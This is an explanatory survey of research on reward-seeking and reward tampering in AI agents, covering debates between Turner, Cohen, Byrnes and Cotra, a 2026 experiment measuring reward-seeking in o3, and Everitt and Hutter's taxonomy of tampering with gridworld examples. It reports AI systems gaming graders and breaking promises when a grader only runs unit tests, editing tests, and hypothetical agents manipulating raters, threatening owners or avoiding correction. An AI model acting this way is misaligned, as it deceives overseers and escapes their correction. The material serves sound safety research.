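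Turner accepts that AIXI would seize its reward button, but thinks this is irrelevant in practice because he knows of no real training method that tends towards AIXI. He also grants that some people care about reward for its own sake, and expects advanced agents to have some weaker desires of this kind. In 2023 he added that the essay concerns model-free methods, which strengthen actions directly rather than having the agent plan with a model of the world. Critics replied that these methods are only the most basic kind of reinforcement learning, and that a network good enough at generalizing might learn to plan for reward even when trained with one.

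Turner's robot begins training without any thoughts about reward, but a language model has already read a vast amount of text about graders, tests and reinforcement learning. It may therefore think about its grader from the start, and if doing so helps it earn reward, training will strengthen the habit. The 2022 essay mentioned language models but did not analyse them. Turner wrote in 2025 that he had not understood this point at the time, and that training on human feedback might well reinforce such thoughts. He now regards the question as empirical.

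Cohen replied to the objection in the interview with Hear This Idea. He described an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another. To succeed, it must observe something, such as the score, and treat it as evidence about what it should be doing. The agent can interfere with that observation, whatever it is. He also doubted that an agent could become far better than any person at getting reward without trying to get it. He called evolution a slow and fairly dumb optimizer that had no chance to prepare people for sperm banks, whereas a training algorithm with a model of the world can simulate such a situation in advance and correct the agent for it.

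Part of the dispute is about words. Turner's readers would say that a chess program just wants to win at chess. Cohen would say it believes that reward comes from winning at chess, and he regards the two descriptions as equivalent. But there is still a real disagreement about which agents have to discover their goals from a signal. The video-game player does, but a language model usually reads its task in a prompt and sees no reward while it works, so it has less need to infer its goal from a score. Cohen expects agents that never see their reward while in use to be of limited value for some kinds of work. He may be right, but this is a prediction about what developers will build, and it doesn't show that existing models aim at reward.

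### A button the agent can see

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might behave, argued in 2025 that developers could quite easily make such an agent want a reward button pressed. He has in mind agents that learn a model of the world, use it to plan, and keep learning as they act. If the agent can see the button and someone presses it just before every reward, the agent's learning process will easily identify this striking event as the thing that was good.

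Byrnes compares the button to an addictive drug. A few presses should be enough to make the agent want more, just as one delicious meal is enough to make a person look up the restaurant's opening hours and work out which bus goes there. If the agent wrongly decides that it likes all red buttons, it will press another one, get no reward, and learn that only the real button gives reward. He assumes that the developers have first removed the agent's other drives, so that nothing competes with the button.

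The owner of such an agent could get work out of it by promising to press the button when the work is done. Byrnes thinks this would work for a time, perhaps even for very ambitious projects, although the agent would not care about the project or the owner's welfare. Once it could, it might seize the button, force or drug people into pressing it, or build a robot to press it. It would probably also want to get rid of anyone who might interfere. Byrnes calls the idea a terrible plan and analyses it partly to show how it would fail.

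Byrnes thinks this agent wants people to press the button, rather than wanting the reward itself, much as a hungry person wants food rather than the reward that eating produces in the brain. If it had more power, an agent that wanted reward itself would be satisfied if it could write a high number directly into its own memory, whereas an agent that wants the button pressed might ignore the memory and keep a population of obedient button-pressers.

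Byrnes and Turner disagree less than they seem to. Turner denies that every agent trained by reward will want its reward button pressed, while Byrnes claims that a developer who wanted such an agent could make one. When the reward arrives, the robot in Turner's example is attending to the trash, whereas the one in Byrnes's is attending to the button. What the agent learns to want may therefore depend on details as small as whether it can see the person's hand.

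Hiding the button doesn't clearly solve the problem. If the reward arrives without warning after each piece of work, Byrnes expects the agent to learn to value seeming to have completed the task and to learn that getting caught misbehaving is bad, because its rewards have depended on both.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, commented that it might nevertheless help to aim for agents that seek reward, at least for a transitional period. An agent that wants a good score on its present task may be less likely to scheme for some distant goal, and might be easier to manage. He meant agents that care about reward only within a single training episode. An agent that wanted as much reward as possible over the next century would not have these advantages.

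### What mistaken raters teach

An evaluator's mistakes can also train an agent to aim at reward. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made this argument in a 2022 essay about a powerful model that a company trains on human feedback across many tasks. If the raters never made mistakes, a model that tried to do what they wanted would score as well as one that tried to get high ratings. But some of the raters' mistakes are predictable, such as rating flattery too highly, and the model that aims at high ratings scores better when they make them.

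Suppose the bakery owner orders 100 market studies. For 95 of them, the study that serves her best is also the one she would rate highest. For the other five, she would rate a study with a hidden gap higher. An agent that always does what serves her best gets the top rating 95 times, while an agent that uses predictions of her ratings to choose its work can get it all 100 times. Training would favour the second agent, although its work serves her worse in those five cases.

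Turner's point about selection cannot remove this advantage. In his example, reward and the goal always occur together, so training cannot favour one over the other. Cotra is concerned with cases where one occurs without the other. However, Cotra's argument does not show that training will produce an agent that thinks about ratings. A model might instead pick up five separate bad habits, one for each kind of mistake, without forming a general plan to please its rater.

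Better raters would help, but they might not make the agent honest. If the owner catches the agent hiding a gap and marks it down, the agent may learn to be honest, or it may learn to hide gaps only where she won't look. Cotra thought a sufficiently capable model that knew it was in training would probably learn the second lesson. Both lessons produce the same behaviour wherever the owner looks, so she can't tell from her ratings alone which one the agent learned.

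### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In July 2026, a team from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published an experiment that distinguishes models that seek reward from models that try to please their users. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking by how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's work. A reward-seeking model should change its behaviour when its belief about the grader changes, while a model that tries to please its users should not, unless it treats what the grader rewards as evidence of what users want.

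Models sometimes reveal their beliefs about what graders reward in their written reasoning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) describes a training version of o3 that was asked by a user for a random odd number. A stray block of text seemed to show that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. One model in the study explained that it should side with users because graders would reward that. But models may also act on a belief without writing it down, and if researchers state in the prompt what the grader rewards, a capable model may suspect a test.

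Højmark and colleagues therefore trained the models further to change their beliefs. They wrote descriptions of a fictional world and had a language model turn each one into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The documents described what various parties preferred but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the trained models could not simply copy the behaviour.

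Teaching a model one preference at a time did not work. The team had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, and when it read that European law favoured a certain coding style, it concluded that the leadership must support the law and adopted the style. A model might likewise assume that users want whatever the grader rewards. The solution was to give the grader a rival with the opposite preference, and to train two copies of each model. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a feature f and a rival that prefers its opposite. For the other copy, the two parties swapped preferences. Both copies then did the same tasks, and the researchers compared how often f appeared:

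$$\text{grader gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

R is the share of answers that contain the feature f, G is the grader, D is the rival, and ¬f means the opposite of f. If the first copy uses f in 90% of its answers and the second in 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that sides with the rival has a negative gap.

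For most comparisons, the team used the difference in log-odds instead of percentages:

$$\text{log-odds gap}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Here p is the share of the first copy's answers that contain the feature, and q is the same share for the second copy. A feature that a model already uses 98% of the time can rise by only two percentage points, however sensitive the model is to its grader. Log-odds stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, which makes such cases comparable with the rest.

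The team compared the grader with users of AI coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, and an invented European law. The choice of comparisons matters because the gap measures only the relative influence of two parties, and almost any grader would look powerful next to one the model has no reason to care about. The team expected the law to have little influence in coding tasks and included it as a baseline. It also compared the other parties with one another to check whether models were becoming more responsive to authorities in general.

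The features were matters of style with no right answer, such as whether a program builds a list in one compact expression or in a longer loop. To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. On the other three sets of tasks, it was right about the grader's and the leadership's models, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think this model had learned its role less well, and the model it was made from already favoured the grader.

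### What the measurements found

The main test used four versions of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, saved at different points in a capabilities training run with no safety training. The team trained 36 copies of each version, to cover every pair of parties, every style feature and both directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. Averaged over all the tasks, the gap in the grader's favour over every rival grew from the early versions to the late ones, while the gaps between pairs of rivals changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but the results were mixed on the other two, for reasons the team could not identify.

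The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, but it cannot finish its coding task without the tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The researchers measured how often each copy broke its promise.

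| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern. In one run of the promise test, the late version recalled that the leadership would treat a broken commitment as a serious failure, reasoned that the grader would only run the unit tests, and decided to make the promise and break it.

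The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. The rate fell to 9% when the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though it had also learned that the leadership wanted the task finished. With both sets of documents, the model's honesty matched what it believed the grader rewarded. In the early version, both sets pushed the rate well below where it had started, probably because they all brought honesty to mind.

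The team also tested models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests instead of solving the problem. In the model based on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the average gap in the grader's favour on the list-building feature rose from 33 to 86 points. In one based on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood already had the impression that the Kimi model had internalised the cheating less. Since the documents never mentioned editing tests, these models seem to have learned something more general than that one way of cheating, although the effect in the Kimi model was not consistent across all the tasks.

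These results count against a strong version of Turner's view, in which reward shapes habits and the model hardly thinks about the grader. They fit his later remark about language models quite well. They also partly support Cohen and Cotra, since the late version of o3 evidently had beliefs about its grader and acted on them, but it did not hold up a piece of paper to the camera or try to take over anything.

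The main limitation for the question of human evaluators is that the documents described an automatic program that scores code, not a person. The team itself attributed the trend to reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks. A model that has learned to satisfy such a program may or may not treat a person's approval in the same way. The team suggests that a chat model trained on human ratings might be more alert to its raters in conversation, but it did not test this, and it claims its results only for the kinds of coding task it used.

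The test also doesn't show why a model cares about its grader. Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking terminal when the model wants the grader's approval for its own sake, and instrumental when it wants approval to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding further training that would change that goal. Both kinds of model produce the same gap. They would behave differently if the grader lost its power over them, because the instrumental reward-seeker would no longer need its approval. Greenblatt's hope that reward-seekers would be easier to manage depends on their being terminal and short-sighted, and the 2026 results don't show whether they are either.

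The rising trend also calls for caution because it comes from a single training run of one family of models, on mostly short tasks. The researchers had to adjust their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so a result of zero on a new model might mean only that the model had not absorbed the documents. Some unnoticed difference between the documents about the grader and those about its rivals might also have favoured the grader. That would distort the size of each gap, but it could not easily explain why the gap grew during training, since every version of the model was trained on the same documents.

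### Cheating rates and reward-seeking

Other models provide similar but less direct evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their work to match. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity found signs of awareness of grading in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. When researchers steered Claude Fable 5's internal activity against its representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward in training fell.

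Cheating has not steadily risen or fallen in newer models. In June 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In November, OpenAI reported that its newer GPT-6.2 models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, but scored about the same on most of its other alignment tests.

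Less cheating helps users, but it is weak evidence that a model has stopped seeking reward. If developers improve their graders so that cheating no longer earns reward, a model that cares about its users will not cheat, but neither will a reward-seeker that has noticed the improvement. The late version of o3 kept its promise in 91% of runs when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and someone who saw only those runs would have thought it fairly trustworthy. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being evaluated, which makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret.

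*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) scores whether a model working on a coding task can predict what an imperfect automatic evaluator will accept, separately from whether the model goes on to exploit it. Training models to follow instructions and please human raters seems to make them better at predicting the evaluator, while safety behaviour partly limits cheating. A model could therefore cheat less than its predecessor even though it understands its evaluator better.

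Outside such controlled tests, researchers have to infer a model's motives from what it did and wrote. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. METR investigated and concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring worked.

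## The three kinds of reward tampering, and the case of the reward function

An agent that seeks reward may have several improper ways to get it, and a safeguard against one can leave the others open. If a company locks down the computer that scores an agent's work, the agent can no longer edit the scoring program but can still frighten the person who enters the scores. Everitt and Hutter therefore classified tampering by which part of the reward channel the agent interferes with. They revised their categories twice between 2018 and 2021, and the second revision makes the human evaluator's place in them less obvious.

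### How the categories changed

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, credit the philosopher Toby Ord with the initial idea of sorting "wireheading" into types. Their report covers three ways of providing reward. Developers can write a reward function before the agent starts work and never update it. A person can hand out the reward herself, perhaps with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Or a program can keep learning from a person what it should reward. For each arrangement, Everitt and Hutter drew a diagram of the reward channel and asked whether each part could be faulty or misleading and whether the agent could improperly change it.

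This produced a long list of targets, including the reward signal, the reward function, the agent's sensors, the training data, the person and what the person sees. In the August 2019 paper that replaced the report, Everitt and Hutter grouped the problems into three kinds. Reward function tampering changes the rule, program or decision that assigns reward. Feedback tampering influences the human feedback that trains or corrects the reward function. Observation tampering falsifies the information the reward depends on.

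In March 2021, Everitt and Hutter, now writing with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, reduced the three kinds to two. They renamed observation tampering "RF-input tampering", with RF for reward function, and made feedback tampering a form of reward function tampering, which they redefined. The user assumes that certain conditions will hold, and hopes that the implemented reward function will then match the intended one, at least eventually. The conditions usually include that the agent leaves both the program and its training feedback alone. Under the new definition, an agent tampers with the reward function if it influences the function by making one of these conditions fail.

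The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) still keeps the older division into three kinds of reward tampering. It uses "wireheading" only for rewriting the reward function's source code, and lists influencing the users who train a reward model under a separate heading.

### What the merger gains and hides

The 2021 definition covers some cases that don't fit neatly into the old categories. In one of Everitt and Hutter's examples, a manufacturer sends an agent wireless updates to its reward function, and the agent works out how to write its own update that always gives it the maximum reward. It is hard to say whether this agent has edited a program or forged feedback, but the 2021 definition applies either way. The definition also covers an agent that changes nothing and only avoids the person who would correct it.

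The merger is a problem when the feedback comes from people. The 2021 diagram uses the same arrows for the agent's interference with the reward function and the user's legitimate corrections, and it has no node for the user. It therefore represents an agent that edits a file the same way as an agent that spends a year changing the bakery owner's tastes, even though a developer can restore the file from a backup and nobody can restore the owner's earlier tastes that way.

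The two problems also differ in how well researchers know how to solve them. Abram Demski, in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, had already separated an easy problem of wireheading from a hard one. The easy problem is that an agent that tries to predict and maximize its reward has an incentive to hack whatever supplies the reward. Designers can remove this incentive by having the agent assess its plans with its current utility function, a rule for how good each outcome is. The hard problem is to write that rule when it has to include something like "how much the human likes the plan", since the agent can usually manipulate this.

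In an online discussion of the 2019 paper, Everitt equated Demski's easy problem with reward function tampering and the hard problem with feedback tampering. He did not think observation tampering fitted into this distinction. On this mapping, the 2021 category gives the same name to a problem with a fairly clean solution and a problem without one. The three-way division separates them, so it is better for thinking about human evaluators.

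### A bribe, a lie and a doctored video

A person can play different roles in the reward channel. If the bakery owner's verdict goes straight to the agent as its reward, she is the reward function, because she turns information about the world into a number. If her ratings train a reward model, the model is the reward function and she supplies the feedback. In both cases she judges from a document, a screen or a video, so her verdict depends on observations that the agent may control.

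Suppose an agent bribes its human evaluator to give its work five stars. She sees the work accurately, but she no longer reports what she thinks of it. The agent has tampered with the reward function if her stars are the reward, and with the feedback if her stars are used to train a reward model.

Suppose the agent falsely tells her that its forecast rests on three years of data. She applies the same standards as before, but to false information. If her star ratings are the reward, this is observation tampering. If they train a reward model, her mistaken rating becomes a mistaken training example, so the lie is also feedback tampering. In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter use "data corruption" for altering the ratings, the rater or what the rater sees, because when ratings train a reward model, all three cause harm through the training data.

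A doctored video is like the lie, except that a program might evaluate it instead of a person. If a cleaning robot sent an edited video of a spotless kitchen to a reward model that scores videos directly, the tampering would involve no human.

| What the agent does | Her verdict is the reward | Her verdict trains a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Bribes her to give five stars | Reward function tampering | Feedback tampering |
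| Tells her that incomplete data are complete | Observation tampering | Feedback tampering, through what she believes |
| Supplies a doctored video | Observation tampering | Feedback tampering if she watches it, observation tampering if the model scores it |

Some lies don't fit the middle row. If the agent persuades her that long studies are always more rigorous, it changes how she will judge every later study, even those she sees accurately. When her verdict is the reward, this is closer to reward function tampering.

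Threats are harder to classify. In a story from the 2018 report, a woman rewards her household robot with a remote control that works only with her fingerprint and encrypts its signals. The robot takes her vinyl records hostage and threatens to smash one each time she gives it less than the maximum rating. It also smashes them when somebody approaches or its charger loses power.

Everitt and Hutter listed this under people's inability to provide correct reward, not as a case of the robot changing its owner, reasoning that someone who gives in to threats is a badly specified reward function for what she wants. This would make the threat a kind of gaming, since the robot exploits a weakness she already had. Under the 2021 definition, it is tampering if the designers assumed that nobody would threaten her. Tampering seems the more natural answer, but it depends on what the designers assumed,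 which they may never have written down. Everitt and Hutter accept that a description of the agent's environment is not enough to determine whether an act is tampering. Somebody also has to specify which part of the environment counts as the reward function and which ways of influencing it are not allowed.

### Rocks, diamonds and a reward the agent can rewrite

Reward function tampering is simplest to analyse when the function is a program. Everitt and Hutter's world of rocks and diamonds is a small grid, where the agent pushes objects towards the goal area by walking into them. The user wants only diamonds there. At each step, the agent's reward is

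$$R = w_{\text{diamond}}\times(\text{diamonds in goal}) + w_{\text{rock}}\times(\text{rocks in goal})$$

The two weights are the part of the reward function that can change. Each is either +1 or −1 and has its own tile on the grid, and its sign flips when the agent stands on that tile. The user also has a tile, and when the agent walks over it, the user sets the weights correctly, to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The weights start out wrong, so at first the agent earns a point for each rock and loses one for each diamond. The designers assume that the agent will not walk around the user or step on the weights.

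Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond, and the goal area has room for all three. The intended reward always counts a diamond as +1 and a rock as −1.

| What happens to the weights | Diamond weight | Rock weight | Best contents of the goal area | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent leaves them alone and avoids the user | −1 | +1 | Two rocks | 2 | −2 |
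| The user corrects them | +1 | −1 | One diamond | 1 | 1 |
| The agent flips the diamond weight and avoids the user | +1 | +1 | Two rocks and one diamond | 3 | −1 |

A standard reinforcement learning agent tries to maximize observed reward, so it sets both weights to +1, which makes every object on the grid worth a point, and then collects everything. The user's correction would make the agent lose points for collecting rocks again.

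Tampering does not always increase the agent's total reward. If the detour to the diamond weight's tile takes five steps, during which the agent could have earned 2 points a step from rocks, tampering gives a higher total only when more than 15 steps remain. An agent that plans less far ahead would leave the tile alone and collect rocks.

In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a post that accompanied the 2019 paper, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe training agents in an earlier version of this world. They took its main mechanism from *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which the player can change some of the rules by pushing around the words that state them. In their version, the reward function starts out correct and rewards collecting diamonds, but there are more rocks than diamonds. The standard agent quickly learned to get more reward by pushing the reward word first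 and then collecting rocks. It received more reward than an agent with the remedy described below, but collected far fewer diamonds.

An agent that can rewrite the reward function can also remove any penalty the designer adds for changing the weights, however large, because the old function stops applying once it is replaced. Designers could also isolate or encrypt the function, but Everitt and colleagues expect this to work only up to a point, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences.

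### Judging the future by the present reward function

The remedy is to change what the agent maximizes, so that rewriting the function no longer brings it any benefit. Everitt and Hutter call it current-RF optimization and suggest that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to propose it, in 2007, for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. The change is a single subscript:

$$\text{standard agent: } \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \text{current-RF agent: } \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

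Here k is the step at which the agent chooses an action, S is the state of the world at a later step t, and Θ stands for the weights. The standard agent scores each future state with the weights that will be in force at step t, while the current-RF agent scores it with the weights in force at step k. In the 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter describe the standard agent as simulating evaluations and the current-RF agent as evaluating simulations.

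The standard agent expects 3 points a step from flipping the diamond weight and moving the two rocks and the diamond to the goal area. The current-RF agent predicts the same outcome but scores it with the present weights, which count the diamond as −1. It therefore values the plan at only 1 point a step, compared with 2 for leaving the weights alone and collecting just the rocks. The agent might score higher if its present weights were more generous, but they were fixed before it began to choose, so nothing it does can affect them.

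For this to work, the agent needs what Everitt and colleagues call query access, which means it can query the reward function for the reward of any imagined state, including states that will never occur. This suits agents that plan with a model of the world, and Everitt and colleagues believe most algorithms for such agents would be fairly easy to convert. Agents without such a model are harder to convert because they learn only from rewards they have received, which come from whatever reward function was in force at the time.

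The 2018 report left open the problem of agents without a model. In the 2019 experiment, Everitt and colleagues got around it by having the agent learn to estimate separately how many diamonds and how many rocks each action would eventually bring to the goal area. The current reward description determined which estimate the agent acted on, and this agent did not tamper. The method requires knowing beforehand the few quantities the reward could be based on, and nobody has such a list for everything a person might like or dislike in a market study.

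The remedy also concerns the objective that developers set, and Everitt and Hutter say they do not address trained models that acquire goals of their own. If developers trained a neural network on this objective, Turner's and Cotra's questions about what goals the network had learned would still be open.

### Avoiding correction or accepting it

A current-RF agent can work against itself. It may push rocks into the goal area, meet the user, and then have to push them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and Hutter describe two ways to design an agent whose objective can change like this, and the two designs lead to opposite results in the gridworld.

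One type of agent predicts that its reward function may change and that its later actions will follow the new function. It foresees that if it walks over the user's tile, it will then collect the diamond instead of rocks. By its present weights, that future is worth −1 point a step, while collecting rocks undisturbed is worth 2. It therefore walks around the user, leaves the weights alone and gathers rocks. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents would generally want to preserve their goals for this reason.

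With the invented numbers, this outcome is worse for the user than ordinary tampering, because the intended reward is −2 a step instead of −1. The agent no longer rewrites its reward function, but it protects one that was wrong from the start. This is still tampering by the 2021 definition, because the designers had assumed the agent would not walk around the user. In the version with the *Baba Is You* mechanism, the function starts out correct, so protecting it would do no harm and might even help if somebody else tried to push the word.

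When corrections come from a person, this design gives the agent a motive to act against that person. Everitt and Hutter noted in 2018 that such an agent with a learned reward function would want to stop further feedback from training it, and could do so by incapacitating the person or organization that provides the feedback. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a subtler version. An agent that is supposed to learn its values by asking its programmer questions can often predict the answers. If it expects an answer that would change its values in a way it now dislikes, it may not ask, or may phrase the question to get a different answer.

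In the other design, the agent plans at every step as though its present weights will guide all its later actions, even if it could work out that they won't. The user's tile then makes no difference to the value of any plan, so the agent has no reason to avoid it. In the gridworld, the agent walks past the user, who corrects the weights. From the next step on, the agent plans with the correct weights and gathers the diamond. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong used the same idea in 2016 to design agents that do not resist interruption.

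Some familiar learning methods may already differ in whether they account for changes to the reward function. Q-learning estimates an action's value assuming the agent will act optimally afterwards, so it may naturally ignore the possibility that a changed reward function will change how the agent acts. SARSA, a related method, bases its estimates on what the agent actually does afterwards, and some variants may naturally plan around the change.

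The agent that ignores changes is easier to correct, but it has weaknesses. It does not seek correction: it meets the user in the gridworld only because the user is on its way, and if the user stood in a far corner, it would go on collecting rocks. It also doesn't guard its reward function. It would walk over the diamond weight's tile if that lay on the shortest route, and it wouldn't try to stop a hacker from changing the weights. If it built other agents to help it, correcting the original would not correct the helpers.

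It also cannot use what it knows about future corrections. In an example from the 2018 report, an agent has worked out that people disapprove of stealing, but its learned reward function does not yet reflect this. The agent carries out a plan to steal because its current function rewards the plan, and it stops only when people notice and correct it. An agent that took future corrections into account might never have started.

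Everitt and Hutter say that the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. Letting the user change it seems more important when the reward function is supposed to capture what people want, since the first attempt will almost certainly contain mistakes. The order in which developers try the designs also matters because, as the 2018 report points out, an agent that plans around changes will resist being converted into one that ignores them, while an agent that ignores changes won't resist the opposite conversion.

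### Three assumptions about the reward function

Everitt and Hutter's results hold only if certain arrows are missing from the diagram. They think these assumptions would have been easy to miss without the diagrams and will not be fully true in many settings.

The reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If other companies' agents could read the function before deciding whether to cooperate, an agent might rewrite its function to look more trustworthy. It would gain from this even by the standard of its present function, because it could make better deals.

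The reward function must be state-based, meaning that the reward at each step depends on the state of the world at that step and not on which reward function is in force. A designer might add a bonus point for every step at which the rock weight is −1, perhaps to encourage the agent to accept correction. This would break the assumption and give the agent a direct reason to control the weight.

The reward function must also be uninformative, meaning that the agent can't learn anything about how the world works from changes in the function. Otherwise, the agent may alter the function as an experiment, because it could learn something useful from the user's reaction.

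The first two assumptions are enough to ensure that an agent that ignores future changes to its reward function has no incentive to influence that function at all. It has no incentive to experiment because it plans as though it will never see its future reward functions. For an agent that plans around changes, Everitt and Hutter need all three assumptions, and even then they can show only that it has no incentive to influence the reward function except to preserve the current one.

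### When the reward function is a person

A program on a secure computer could come close to meeting these assumptions, but a person who gives the reward herself violates all of them. For example, her standards are not private, because they affect her other actions as well as how many stars she gives.

Suppose the bakery owner's agent judges possible futures by her present standards, as the remedy requires. By those standards a profitable second shop would be excellent, but she is too cautious to open one. If the agent could make her more reckless, she would open the shop, and the result might score well by her present standards. The agent therefore has a reason to change her even under the remedy, because the benefit comes from the shop and not from any more generous ratings she might give later.

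The agent can also learn from her judgement. If she suddenly marks down every study that assumes low rents, the agent can guess that rents have gone up, and an agent that plans around changes might provoke her to learn from her reaction. Her verdicts also depend on more than the state of the business. She may care what kind of judge she becomes, and dread becoming satisfied with careless work. An agent that shared this concern would have a reason to influence her standards to protect them, which she might welcome or find intolerable.

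The more basic difficulty is that the agent has no query access to her. A program can score a million imagined futures overnight, but the owner can judge only a few descriptions, and the agent would have to write them. It could make a bad future sound attractive, which brings back the problem of the lie. It could instead query a learned model of her, but it would have to build that model from the rewards she has given, and the mirror-world proof showed how little those rewards can establish. Everitt and Hutter add that protecting the model from change would not help much either, because protection is useful only once the agent has a good model.

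Without the remedy, the agent again maximizes the reward it actually receives. Everitt and Hutter prove that, for such an agent, any course of events in which the person always gives the maximum reward is as good as any other, however the agent brought it about. Their hypothetical examples include a drug that makes her happy and likely to approve of anything, and subtle cues that give her a false memory of something wonderful the agent did but was never rewarded for. The agent could also hack her news feed and add stories about how much it has improved the world.

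Everitt and Hutter concluded that direct human reward "offers more problems than solutions", and used its failure to justify putting a learned reward function between the person and the agent. The agent can query this function as often as it likes, so it can again judge the future by the present function, and the person can keep correcting the function as she notices its mistakes. The agent then has less reason to seize the reward itself, but it may have a new reason to influence what she teaches the function.

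## Feedback tampering, or changing what people say and want

People who correct a reward function while the agent works can close loopholes that nobody foresaw, but the agent can then affect what the function learns. Over a year of market studies, the bakery owner's agent could get more reward by scoring well under the current reward model, or by getting the owner to give ratings that make it easier to score well under the next one.

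### From action to feedback to reward

In the diagram that Everitt and Hutter drew for this problem in August 2019, the agent can gain reward in two ways. It can change the state of the world, which the reward function then scores, or it can change how the function scores that state. The second way goes through the person:

$$\text{action}\rightarrow\text{state}\rightarrow\text{feedback}\rightarrow\text{learned reward function}\rightarrow\text{reward}$$

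If feedback no longer affected the reward function, the AI would have no incentive to tamper with the feedback, but the person would also be unable to correct anything.

In Everitt and Hutter's hypothetical examples, AIs interfere with this path at different points. In one, an AI runs the water, electricity, traffic and public funding of a city called AItopia, and learns from preferences that residents submit on a website. While trying out a better website, the AI discovers that it can submit unlimited preferences itself. It soon approves everything it does, and the residents' votes hardly count any more. A secure voting system might solve this problem, because the residents themselves have not changed.

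Secure voting would not prevent a robot from asking suggestive questions. For example, a robot that finds rocks easier to collect than diamonds might tell its user that people who choose rocks will enjoy great luxury in the afterlife, then ask which she would prefer. She will predictably choose rocks, and the reward model will treat her answer as evidence of what she wants.

Other examples change the person more deeply. A social network that earns reward for "likes" gradually erodes a user's intellectual integrity until he likes whatever it shows him. Everitt and Hutter mark this example as possibly real. The drug that makes people approve of anything and the false memories of good deeds could increase an agent's reward when a person gives it directly, and they also work when the person's feedback trains a reward model. They may do more damage in the second case, because a rating used for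 training can affect the scores of all the agent's later work.

### The expert and the fool

Everitt and Hutter analyse the incentive by adding two advisers to their world of rocks and diamonds. The user may like or dislike each kind of object, which gives four equally likely sets of wishes. The expert reports +1 for an object the user likes and −1 for one the user dislikes. The fool always reports +1 for both. The reward model takes as correct the reports of whichever adviser the agent visits.

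Suppose one diamond and one rock are within reach, and the user wants only the diamond. If the agent asks the expert, it collects the diamond and earns 1 point, and the user gains 1. If it asks the fool, it collects both objects and earns 2 points, but the unwanted rock cancels out the diamond's value and the user gains nothing. The same formulas give the results for the other possible wishes.

| What the user wants | Reward after asking the expert | Value to the user | Reward after asking the fool | Value to the user |
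|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only diamonds | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Only rocks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A standard agent therefore seeks out the fool. It can make this choice without knowing anything about the user, because the fool's answer never gives it less reward than the expert's.

Everitt and Hutter also work through a smaller version, in which the fool always says "rock" and lets the agent swap a hard task for an easy one. The user wants diamonds, and the expert has already said so. Each attempt to find a diamond succeeds a quarter of the time, while looking for a rock always succeeds. With two actions left, the agent can look for diamonds twice and expect 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 points, or it can ask the fool and then pick up a rock, which earns 1 point but gets the user no diamonds. With ten actions left, the same two plans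 would have expected scores of 2.5 and 9 points.

Having an agent judge plans by its present reward function, the remedy when it can rewrite a program, gives mixed results against feedback tampering. In another variant, both advisers, the expert and the fool, chase the agent to give it their feedback. An agent that takes future changes to its reward function into account runs away from both. Once one catches it, it runs only from the other. An agent that ignores future changes learns from whichever adviser it meets, so its designers have to make good feedback much more common than bad. It might also accidentally destroy the user's means of giving feedback, since its plans don't depend on keeping them.

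### Learning that the agent can steer

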